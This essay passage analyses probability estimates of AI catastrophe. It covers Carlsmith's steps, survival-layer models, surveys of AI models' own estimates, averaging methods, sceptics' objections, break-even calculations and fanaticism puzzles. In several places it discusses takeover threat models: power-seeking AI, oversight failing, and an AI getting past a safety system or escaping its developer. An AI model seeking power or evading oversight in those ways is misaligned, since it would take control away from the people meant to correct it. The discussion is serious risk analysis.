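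### Breaking the argument into steps

A person who doesn't know how to estimate the chance of catastrophe may still have views about what would have to happen first. In a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six conditions that would all have to hold for power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones held.

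| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its own strategic position | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
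| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the individual probabilities could produce an increase that large, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the product to 12%.

A long chain of steps can make almost any outcome look unlikely, because each step with a probability below 100% lowers the product. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the next one. If unsafe AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, we would have learned that safety methods had failed and that companies had used the systems anyway. The probability of the next step should reflect both facts.

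In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) start from four ways humanity might survive, which they call technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for AI ever to become powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, people ban dangerous research. Under alignment, powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy people. Under oversight, people reliably detect and disable any AI that does want to destroy them. Humanity is doomed only if all four fail.

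They see a serious difficulty with each. Progress in AI has been fast and shows no obvious barrier. A ban would require rival countries and companies to give up something very valuable. AI systems would compete with people for scarce resources and might resist human control. Oversight would have to keep working as AI became more powerful.

They estimate the probability of doom by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed. The next table works through two of their examples.

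| Layer | Chance it works, for someone hopeful about alignment | Chance it works, for someone hopeful about a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that all four fail | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6% | 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 47.9% |

If every layer has a 10% chance of working, the probability of doom is about 66%. At 50% per layer it is 6.25%, and at 90% it is one in 10,000. Doom is therefore 6,561 times as likely at 10% per layer as at 90%, while survival is only about three times as likely at 90% (99.99%) as at 10% (34%). Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply the 6,561 figure to survival. If each layer has between a 5% and a 25% chance of working, the probability of doom ranges from 32% to 81%, but the paper incorrectly gives the lower end as 24%.

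The paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on these slips. Suppose someone is 80% confident that one of the two plateaus will protect humanity. To put the chance of doom below 5%, she must also think that alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of working if both plateaus fail. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties they describe make such confidence hard to justify.

The model's results are hard to compare with other estimates for two reasons. The model covers several thousand years, so a layer that would probably hold until 2100 may still fail later. And its definition of doom includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes a takeover in which AI governs and otherwise lets people live as they like.

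The model also assumes that one working layer is enough for survival. Some pessimists think that survival requires several things to go right, such as solving alignment, persuading every developer to use the solution and preventing theft of the systems. People who agree on the probability of each condition can therefore still reach very different estimates of doom. If each of three conditions has an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of doom is 87.5% if humanity needs all three and 12.5% if any one is enough.

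### When the layers fail together

The layers can share causes of failure, as a nuclear plant's cooling pump and its backup can. If companies race each other recklessly, the world is less likely to agree on a ban, take time over alignment or pay for careful oversight. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this by asking how likely each layer is to fail given that the earlier ones have failed. But someone filling in the model may give the same probability they would have given without that information.

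Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful, with each layer failing 20% of the time, or reckless, with each failing 80% of the time. In either world, the failures are independent. Each layer fails 50% of the time on average, yet the chance that all four fail is (0.2⁴ + 0.8⁴)/2, or about 21%. The second row of the table shows the same calculation for someone who is 90% confident that the world is careful.

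| Chance that each layer fails in a careful world | In a reckless world | Average | All four fail, ignoring the shared cause | All four fail, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 6.25% | 20.6% |
| 1% | 91% | 10% | 0.01% | 6.9% |

Dependence between the layers changes optimists' estimates by the largest factor. In the second row, it multiplies the chance of doom by almost 700, because nearly all of the danger comes from the small chance that the world is reckless. The correct conditional inputs for the first row would be 50%, 68%, 76% and 79% for layers one to four. They rise because each failure makes it more likely that the world is reckless, and therefore that the next layer will fail too.

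Layers can also work against each other, because oversight that works for a while can make a ban less likely. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the disaster is averted, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned the research. This doesn't justify allowing such a disaster, and smaller accidents or narrow escapes might also lead to a ban.

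In *What are the odds?*, a reply to the paper, Grossi (2025) argues that someone with no idea how likely the layers are to work should give doom a higher probability than the model first suggests, because of how the layers are related. An obvious way to represent total ignorance is to give each of the four layers a 50% chance of working, which makes the probability of doom 6.25%. Another is to treat the model's five endings as equally likely. A particular layer saves humanity in four of them and none does in the fifth, so the probability of doom is 20%. It is also 20% if all four layers share one unknown failure rate that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. Total ignorance is therefore no reason to prefer 6.25% to 20%.

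Grossi adds that two deeper kinds of uncertainty affect every such estimate. People may not know what their options would lead to, and their list of possibilities may be incomplete. The true risk would be lower than the product if the list omits a layer of protection, and higher if it omits a cause that could defeat several layers at once.

### Asking AI systems

In November 2026 Kauk put Grace's general question, word for word, to 241 AI language models from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability, a 90% confidence range and the most likely cause. Kauk asked each model five times at every available setting for how long it reasons before answering.

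The models' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human researchers' answers varied five times as much. The most likely cause was loss of control over AI in 88% of the models' answers, competition between developers in 10%, and deliberate misuse in hardly any.

Agreement among 241 models is weaker evidence than it looks because developers train them on much of the same text, including reports of Grace's surveys. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the explanations. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging all 241 gives about as much information as averaging two models with independent errors. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how companies train the models to behave.

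More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million tokens (fragments of text) to 13.2% at $16. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates, but at the maximum setting it raised the top of the models' ranges by 2.7 percentage points. Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher.

This may be because capable models assess the danger better, or because they retain more of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests that one could distinguish these explanations by training a model without any published estimates and checking whether its answer changes. Until someone does this, an AI model's estimate of 10% adds little to the human surveys. A single answer is also unreliable, because almost half of all the variation was between repeated answers from the same model at the same setting.

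### Averaging estimates that disagree

Producing a single probability of catastrophe requires combining estimates that differ widely. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports that published averages differed by more than a factor of ten, and relies instead on a personal estimate of 50% for AI.

The method of averaging estimates can matter as much as the choice of experts. The main alternative to the arithmetic mean is to convert each probability to odds, take the geometric mean of the odds and convert the result back to a probability. This is the same as averaging the log odds, which Yudkowsky proposed as a measure of progress. For estimates of 0.1% and 50% (odds of 1:999 and 1:1), the arithmetic mean is about 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3%.

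The 2022 forum essay "Dissolving AI Risk", written under the name Froolow, used the second method to argue that the danger is much lower than people think. Froolow collected people's estimates for each step of Carlsmith's argument and combined them at random to simulate many possible worlds. The geometric mean of the odds across these worlds corresponded to a risk of about 1.6%.

Multiplying uncertain probabilities produces many small results and a few large ones, so the most common result is lower than the average. Suppose an argument has four steps, and each step's true probability is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, independently of the others. In the most common case, two steps are at 20% and two at 80%, which makes the risk 2.6%. The average over all cases is 6.25%, because in one case out of sixteen every step is at 80% and the risk is 41%.

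Critics of the essay replied that decisions need the arithmetic mean. Imagine a pill that is equally likely to come from either of two factories. One factory's pills kill one in 1,000 people who take them, and the other's kill half. Someone who swallows the pill has a 25% chance of dying, and telling her 3% would be a dangerous mistake. Likewise, if we don't know whether we live in a low-risk or high-risk world, our chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the two worlds' risks, weighted by how likely each world is.

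The objection holds for decisions that people must make before they know which world they are in, but the essay's simulation is still useful for other purposes. If most worlds are fairly safe and a few are extremely dangerous, it is worth spending a lot to find out which kind ours is, as it was for the planner who could learn the yearly risk before switching AI on.

Geometric averaging makes more sense for combining several people's readings of the same evidence. On forecasting platforms, it has often been more accurate than the arithmetic mean on resolved questions. But one extremely confident answer can greatly change the average. If two people say 10% and a third says one in a million, the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.2%, and a single answer of zero makes the whole average zero. Some of Grace's respondents did answer zero, so anyone applying the method to their answers must first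 replace the zeros with some small number, and the choice of number could largely determine the result.

The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, since one person in ten who says 99% adds almost ten percentage points to it. The median ignores extremes at both ends, so it is a stable description of a group but not a probability that anyone should act on. If 60 out of 100 experts put the risk at 1% and 40 put it at 50%, the median is 1%, but someone who thought each expert equally likely to be right should put the risk at about 21%.

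### How the choice of event changes the number

In a 2023 post called "My views on 'doom'", Paul Christiano gave separate probabilities for several events.

| Event | Christiano's probability in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die from any cause within ten years of building powerful AI | 20% |
| AI takes over, either soon or further in the future | 22% |
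| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |

The 20% includes 9 percentage points for other causes, such as a war made more destructive by rapid change. The 46% is more than twice the chance of takeover because people could ruin the future without losing control to AI, for example by locking in a bad government.

The earlier calculations change a lot depending on which of these figures is used as Christiano's p(doom). The last row is closest to existential catastrophe, and it implies a 54% chance of survival. If the future given survival is worth 10% of the best feasible one, its expected value is 0.054. Treating the 20% figure as the chance of existential catastrophe would instead give 0.08, almost 50% higher. He also warned that his numbers were imprecise, and that he might say 33%, 50% or 66% on different days without having learned anything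 new.

By autumn 2026 he was much more worried about the near future. In September he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In November he called takeover within three years a "coin flip" if AI development proceeds at full speed. That is over twice the 22% he gave in 2023, but the earlier estimate covered a much longer period and didn't assume full-speed development.

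Some of the highest estimates from other people are also high because of the conditions they assume. The AI Futures Project's figure of 75%, which Gan used, comes from an illustrative example in which developers advance at full speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same 75% and then 25%, which the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 as the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. In that model, racing adds 69 percentage points to the risk with the first figure and 21 with the second. Racing is much more dangerous than coordination in both cases, but the estimated benefit of coordinating depends heavily on which figure is used.

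A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* asked why Samotsvety's estimate was 25% when the tournament's superforecasters gave 2.13%. Samotsvety was estimating the chance of an AI takeover, while the superforecasters were estimating the chance of mass deaths, which a takeover needn't involve. Differences between the two groups of forecasters must also explain part of the gap, because the difference in questions could account for all of it only if takeovers rarely caused mass deaths.

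The events being estimated can differ even more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks, and their estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes this as a one-in-five chance that within five years AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 1% chance of a far larger catastrophe by 2030 if progress is rapid. The two figures don't conflict, because an AI system could have dangerous capabilities without anyone dying.

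Differences in time frame are easier to adjust for. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave a one-in-three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, one of several estimates collected in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Williams's figure is about twice Turner's, but if the risk is the same every year, it becomes 33% a year against Turner's 4%, or about eight times as high. Williams also assumed that governments don't regulate AI and that developers don't agree to slow down. Other researchers give no time frame, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in the estimate from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, so their figures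 can't be converted to annual risks.

| Who | Event | Deadline or condition | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100, slow progress | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Median expert | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100, rapid progress | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 241 AI models (median) | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None | 10% | Kauk |
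| Neel Nanda | Extinction | None given | At least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | Above 10% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| 272 experts | Dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm | Five years | 21.5% | Axios |
| Alex Turner | AI kills humanity | Ten years | 33% | EconoTimes |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction | None given | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
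| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | Three years, at the fastest possible pace | About 50% | Wells |
| Marcus Williams | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| AI Futures Project | Irreversible loss of control | While AI advances at full speed | 75% | Gan |

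## The view that these probabilities cannot carry the calculation

Estimates of the risk from AI run from a small fraction of 1% to well over 50%, and some people think none of them is good enough to use. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most careful version of the case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that nobody can justify any particular figure well enough for a government to act on it, though they don't mind if companies and private donors use such forecasts. They don't argue that the risk is zero, or that giving a probability for a unique event is meaningless.

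### Three ways to support a probability

If two people said there was an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, a sensible official would ask how they knew. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify such a forecast to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a "reference class", and choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to classify. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, suggested treating a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference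 classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot learn from any of these how likely people are to build superintelligence or to lose control of it.

A good theory can take the place of past cases in estimating a probability. A poker player can calculate the odds of a hand she has never seen. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any that people have seen hit the Earth, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin farming worldwide. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government. Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument has the form of a deduction, but each of its six probabilities is a personal judgement.

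That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a fairly high estimate from an AI specialist was at least 100 times a fairly low one from a superforecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI system that cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone.

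### Whether a track record can help

Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record at ordinary forecasting is little reason to trust someone's forecasts of extinction, just as a person who predicts elections well may know nothing about aliens.

They also make a statistical argument about two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely, even a one-in-a-million event. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare dangers ten-thousandfold and keep an excellent record.

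The figure of a hundred million is misleading because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, which makes the small difference in their skill hard to distinguish from luck. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none happens, she already looks wrong, because her forecasts implied only a 5% chance of that outcome. Organisers can therefore detect exaggeration by asking many questions about rare events, but they still can't show that a person who is accurate about bank failures and dam collapses is accurate about superintelligence.

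Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. These suspicions are reasonable, but their suggestion that scoring rules encourage exaggeration is weaker. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. Suppose she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Her best report is the average, about 0.5%, which is near the top of her range but is also the right figure to use in a decision.

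They set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk because they think those who want to restrict other people's freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a rule about what a government must show, and it isn't evidence of how large the danger is.

### What a government owes its citizens

Unlike someone betting on a horse, a government that stops companies from publishing their AI models owes people an explanation, especially when the ban burdens some people much more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If an official can't explain how they arrived at a 10% estimate, the people burdened by the ban can reasonably reject the estimate.

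The principle is a good objection to anyone who would justify restricting AI research by quoting a survey. But people can also reasonably object, as Olle Häggström does, to a company that exposes them to a risk of death without asking them. If the government leaves the company alone, it settles that dispute in the company's favour, so it owes the people at risk an explanation too.

Officials may also learn little from these numbers. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears.

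Harford, an economist and columnist, wonders what a p(doom) figure is for. People make predictions as small talk, to get attention, or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to help with a decision. Even an accurate forecast may not help. Planners at a maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking which machines would supply it. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not have foreseen laptops and games consoles. Similarly, someone could know that the risk from AI was exactly 10% without knowing whether to fear a rogue system, an engineered plague or a coup, each of which calls for different precautions.

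Harford sees more promise in a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which Tetlock helps to run. It forecasts AI harms ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. The forecast chance of the largest harm is below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Within a few years, people can check whether the smaller harms happened and score those forecasts, and we may learn something from them about larger dangers.

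How much we can learn from small accidents about the chance of a catastrophe depends on how quickly harms become rarer as they get larger. Suppose AI disasters that kill at least 1,000 people happen once a year. If their frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity happens about once in 820,000 years. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths, one happens about every 900 years. A few years of data on small accidents could hardly show which pattern holds for disasters that large. A takeover might not fit either pattern, because a system trying to take control might cause no small accidents first.

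### How the sceptics' view of AI has changed

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They assumed that AI was similar enough to earlier technologies to spread through society as gradually as they did, and contrasted this with the view that superintelligence is coming soon.

By November 2026 they expected more from the technology itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and their new non-profit, STABL, will test for it regularly for early warning. In the first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues still think the pace of change in society will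 depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do.

This last claim is good evidence against sudden mass unemployment, because a hospital or bank takes years to change how it works. It's weaker evidence against catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. An AI system that escaped from its developer wouldn't have to wait either.

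The same essay allows for some precaution. Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for a measure if it responds to harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal law-making. By this standard, voluntary testing of models before release needs relatively little justification, and government licences for every release need a great deal. Requiring more justification for more burdensome measures is sensible, and it is close to what an economist would do with a probability.

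### A choice implies a probability

An official who refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to pay for a precaution. A break-even probability is the risk at which the precaution is exactly worth its cost. If the precaution costs as much as C deaths, removes a fraction f of the risk, and protects N people, the break-even probability is

p = C/(f × N)

Suppose the US government could spend $10 billion on a programme that would remove 1% of whatever risk of extinction AI poses. At the government's usual $10 million per death prevented, the programme is worth funding if it prevents at least 1,000 expected deaths. Counting only the 340 million Americans, it meets that threshold if the risk is at least 1,000/(0.01 × 340 million), or about 0.03%. An official who accepts these figures and rejects the programme is acting as if the risk were below 0.03%, even if she says that nobody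 can know the risk.

A donor who cares equally about everyone in the world could do more good with the money elsewhere. Philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that one malaria charity prevented the death of a young child for every $3,710 it received. If the charity could spend $10 billion equally well, it would prevent 2.7 million deaths. Compared with that, the AI programme would break even at a risk of 3.3%.

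| Share of the risk the programme removes | Break-even risk for the US government | Break-even risk for the donor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 0.33% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 33% |

The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% and its specialists at 3%. Both groups would approve the programme in all three of the government's cases. In the donor's three cases, both would approve it only if it removed a tenth of the risk. People can therefore sometimes decide without a precise probability, as long as they know which side of the break-even point it falls on, and estimates that differ eightfold may well fall on the same side.

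Sceptics can reply that the 1% is as much of a guess as the risk itself, and the choice does depend on both. The share could even be negative. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make catastrophe more likely, because many products would share the same weaknesses, fewer outsiders could do safety research, and safety would depend on nobody stealing or leaking the systems. Someone who believes this can reject such restrictions at any level of risk. But a reader of the 2024 essay replied that if nobody can forecast the effects of AI, it is also hard to be confident that restricting it would make things worse.

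Wide disagreement also does not make a risk negligible, because high estimates contribute the most to an average, as the more dangerous factory did in the pill example. To put the risk below 0.1%, a sceptic would have to believe there is less than a 10% chance that the true figure is 1% or more. That requires considerable confidence, which needs support just as a high estimate does.

Gowers shows how someone can calculate while admitting deep uncertainty. He joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he didn't know how worried to be, not because he was especially worried. He calculates that mathematicians would save eight million lives in expectation if they cut the risk by 0.1%, but he doesn't claim that they will. Even a thousandth of that reduction would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, so the panel would be worth his time unless the mathematicians'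 work was harmful or almost useless.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

Some people take the same arithmetic too far, valuing the far future so highly that any chance of saving it, however small, outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is worth more than anything they could give up.

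Suppose a woman has $2,000 to donate. One charity would certainly save a person from malaria. Another does research with a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of making 10¹⁶ good future lives possible, which is Nick Bostrom's figure for the lives the Earth could support. The research is worth ten lives in expectation, so she should fund it if she follows expected value, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing and someone will die of malaria. Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" for the general principle that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some larger benefit would be better to have at that probability. In his own version of the example, the research has a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. It would still have the higher expected value if the other charity could save a billion people.

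Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing. Each later swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

| Swaps | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
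|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than one in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks worthwhile, but a man who accepts all 50,000 dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must do one of three things. It can be reckless and accept the final ticket. It can be timid and reject some swap, however much larger the prize. Or it can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Most philosophers are reluctant to deny this, because someone who preferred each new ticket to the one before, but the first ticket to the final one, could keep swapping through the same tickets for ever.

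Timidity seems reasonable for one man's lifespan, since he might not want 10¹⁰⁰ years. In *Summary*, a short account of the paper, Francis points out that timidity is much harder to accept when the tickets save other people's lives. Each swap then multiplies the expected number of people saved by almost ten, and it seems wrong to let the additional people die to avoid a 0.1% risk.

One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. Suppose ten billion happy years would bring a person very close to the limit, and she must choose between two bets on a coin toss. In the first, heads gives her ten billion happy years and tails an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails an hour and one second of misery. The limit implies that she should choose the first bet to avoid the extra second of misery, which is hard to believe. An upper limit can also favor bets that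 are very unlikely to succeed. Imagine a near-perfect society whose history seems to have been just as good, though a few people believe that its historians hid a terrible past. If the history was as good as it seems, its total value is already near the limit, and a benefit for everyone alive adds almost nothing. A benefit for a few people that arrives only if the conspiracy theory is true could then be the better choice, because there is much room for improvement only in that case.

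Another approach is to ignore very small probabilities, but it is hard to decide what counts as one outcome. A 50% chance of ten more happy years is made up of countless ways those years could go, each extremely unlikely, so someone who ignored every unlikely outcome would see no value in the offer. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the very best and very worst results an option could have. But any threshold still produces strange choices. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a chance just above it of creating one good life is better than a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives.

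Christian Tarsney, in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), tries to avoid an arbitrary threshold. He starts from a weak rule called stochastic dominance, under which people should choose A over B if, for every level of value, A is at least as likely as B to reach it, and for some level A is more likely to. He argues that once people account for their great uncertainty about how much value the rest of the universe contains, this rule favours the higher expected value in most ordinary choices but lets them refuse extreme long shots.

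Wilkinson accepts fanaticism instead. He thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are too poor to count against it. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one-in-100 chance of a false match as when the chance was one in a million. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on irrelevant facts, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) critically examines this kind of argument, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends it.

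But fanaticism has consequences that are hard to accept. A reckless person would give up any finite benefit for the slightest chance of an infinite one, so a stranger could get anything she owned by promising her eternal life. She would also value some gambles above every prize they could yield. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and gives her one year of life, doubled for each head. The average prize is infinite, so she would prefer the gamble to any finite number of years. But whatever she won would be finite, so she would always want to trade it for another try.

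These puzzles matter much less for a risk of several percent than for claims that a small donation is worth millions of lives because it reduces existential risk by one part in a billion. A 5% chance of extinction means about 410 million expected deaths among people now alive, so nobody needs to count future lives to take it seriously. A 5% risk is 5,000 times the one-in-100,000 threshold, and people insure their houses against much less likely events.

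The probabilities become small again when one person considers what she can do about a large risk. If a million people each cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion, together they cut it by 0.1 percentage points and save Gowers's eight million lives. But if each ignores her own contribution as too small to matter, nobody contributes and those lives are lost. Anyone who ignores probabilities below some threshold should therefore apply that threshold to what the whole group can achieve.

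### Choosing with a range or a worst case

Someone who distrusts any single probability can still compare policies across a range of probabilities. The invented figures below show the value of three policies, on a scale from 0 to 100, if advanced AI turns out to be manageable and if it turns out to be dangerous.

| Policy | AI is manageable | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 100 | 20 |
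| Better defences and monitoring | 99 | 35 |
| Strict limits on development | 70 | 60 |

Taking no precautions has the highest expected value if the chance that AI is dangerous is below about 6%. Strict limits are best above 54%, and improving defences is best in between. Someone who can say only that the chance is between 10% and 50% should choose to improve defences. Someone whose range is 1% to 20% can rule out strict limits but can't choose between the other two without a further rule.

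A very cautious person might choose the policy with the best worst case, a rule called maximin. Here it favours strict limits, because their worst case is 60, compared with 35 and 20 for the other policies. Maximin ignores probability, so the result would be the same if the chance of danger were one in a million. It also cannot rank policies that have the same worst case. That is a serious weakness when choosing AI policy, because people could die out under any policy, including a ban that somebody broke.

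Minimax regret compares each policy with the best policy for the way things turn out, and selects the one whose largest possible loss is smallest. Taking no precautions could lose up to 40 points (60 − 20), strict limits up to 30 (100 − 70), and better defences up to 25 (60 − 35), so the rule selects better defences. It requires no probabilities, but its result depends on which policies are listed and on the values in the table, which may be as uncertain as the risk.

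Narayanan and Kapoor use a less formal version of this reasoning in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want policies that people with very different values can accept, and that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Examples include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, a duty to report accidents, more technical experts in government and more research on how criminals use AI. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 30% could both support all of these.

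Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition between AI developers and the open release of models, and they admit that these policies might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Nobody can recommend the policies without some view of how likely such a system is. If the harm they would do with such a system is 100 times their benefit without one, they are worth having only if the probability of such a system is below about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue the policies cautiously and be ready to change course. That works if the first signs of trouble come early enough for a government to withdraw the policy, but nobody can recall an open model once other people have copied it.

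## Whether building superintelligence resembles risky surgery

Stuart Russell compares building superintelligence to Russian roulette, while Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares it to surgery. A patient with advanced coronary artery disease is deciding whether to have a bypass. Without it, he can expect to live several more months, with a small but slowly rising chance of dying on any given day. The operation carries a much higher risk of killing him immediately, but if it succeeds, he gains many years in better health.

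Suppose a patient has six months to live without an operation and ten years if it succeeds. The operation raises his life expectancy as long as the risk of dying during surgery is below 95%, because (1 − x) × 10 is greater than 0.5 whenever x is below 0.95. Bostrom's 97% limit for superintelligence comes from the same calculation, with 40 years in place of six months and 1,400 years in place of ten.

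Building superintelligence resembles risky surgery in several ways. Giving it up wouldn't make the world safe, just as declining a bypass doesn't make a heart patient safe. The acceptable death rate for an operation also depends on the condition it treats. A 5% risk would be absurd for removing a mole but could be well worth taking for a failing heart. The patient also has to decide when to have the operation. He might wait for a safer method or a more skilful surgeon, but his heart could fail in the meantime.

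### How ill the patient is

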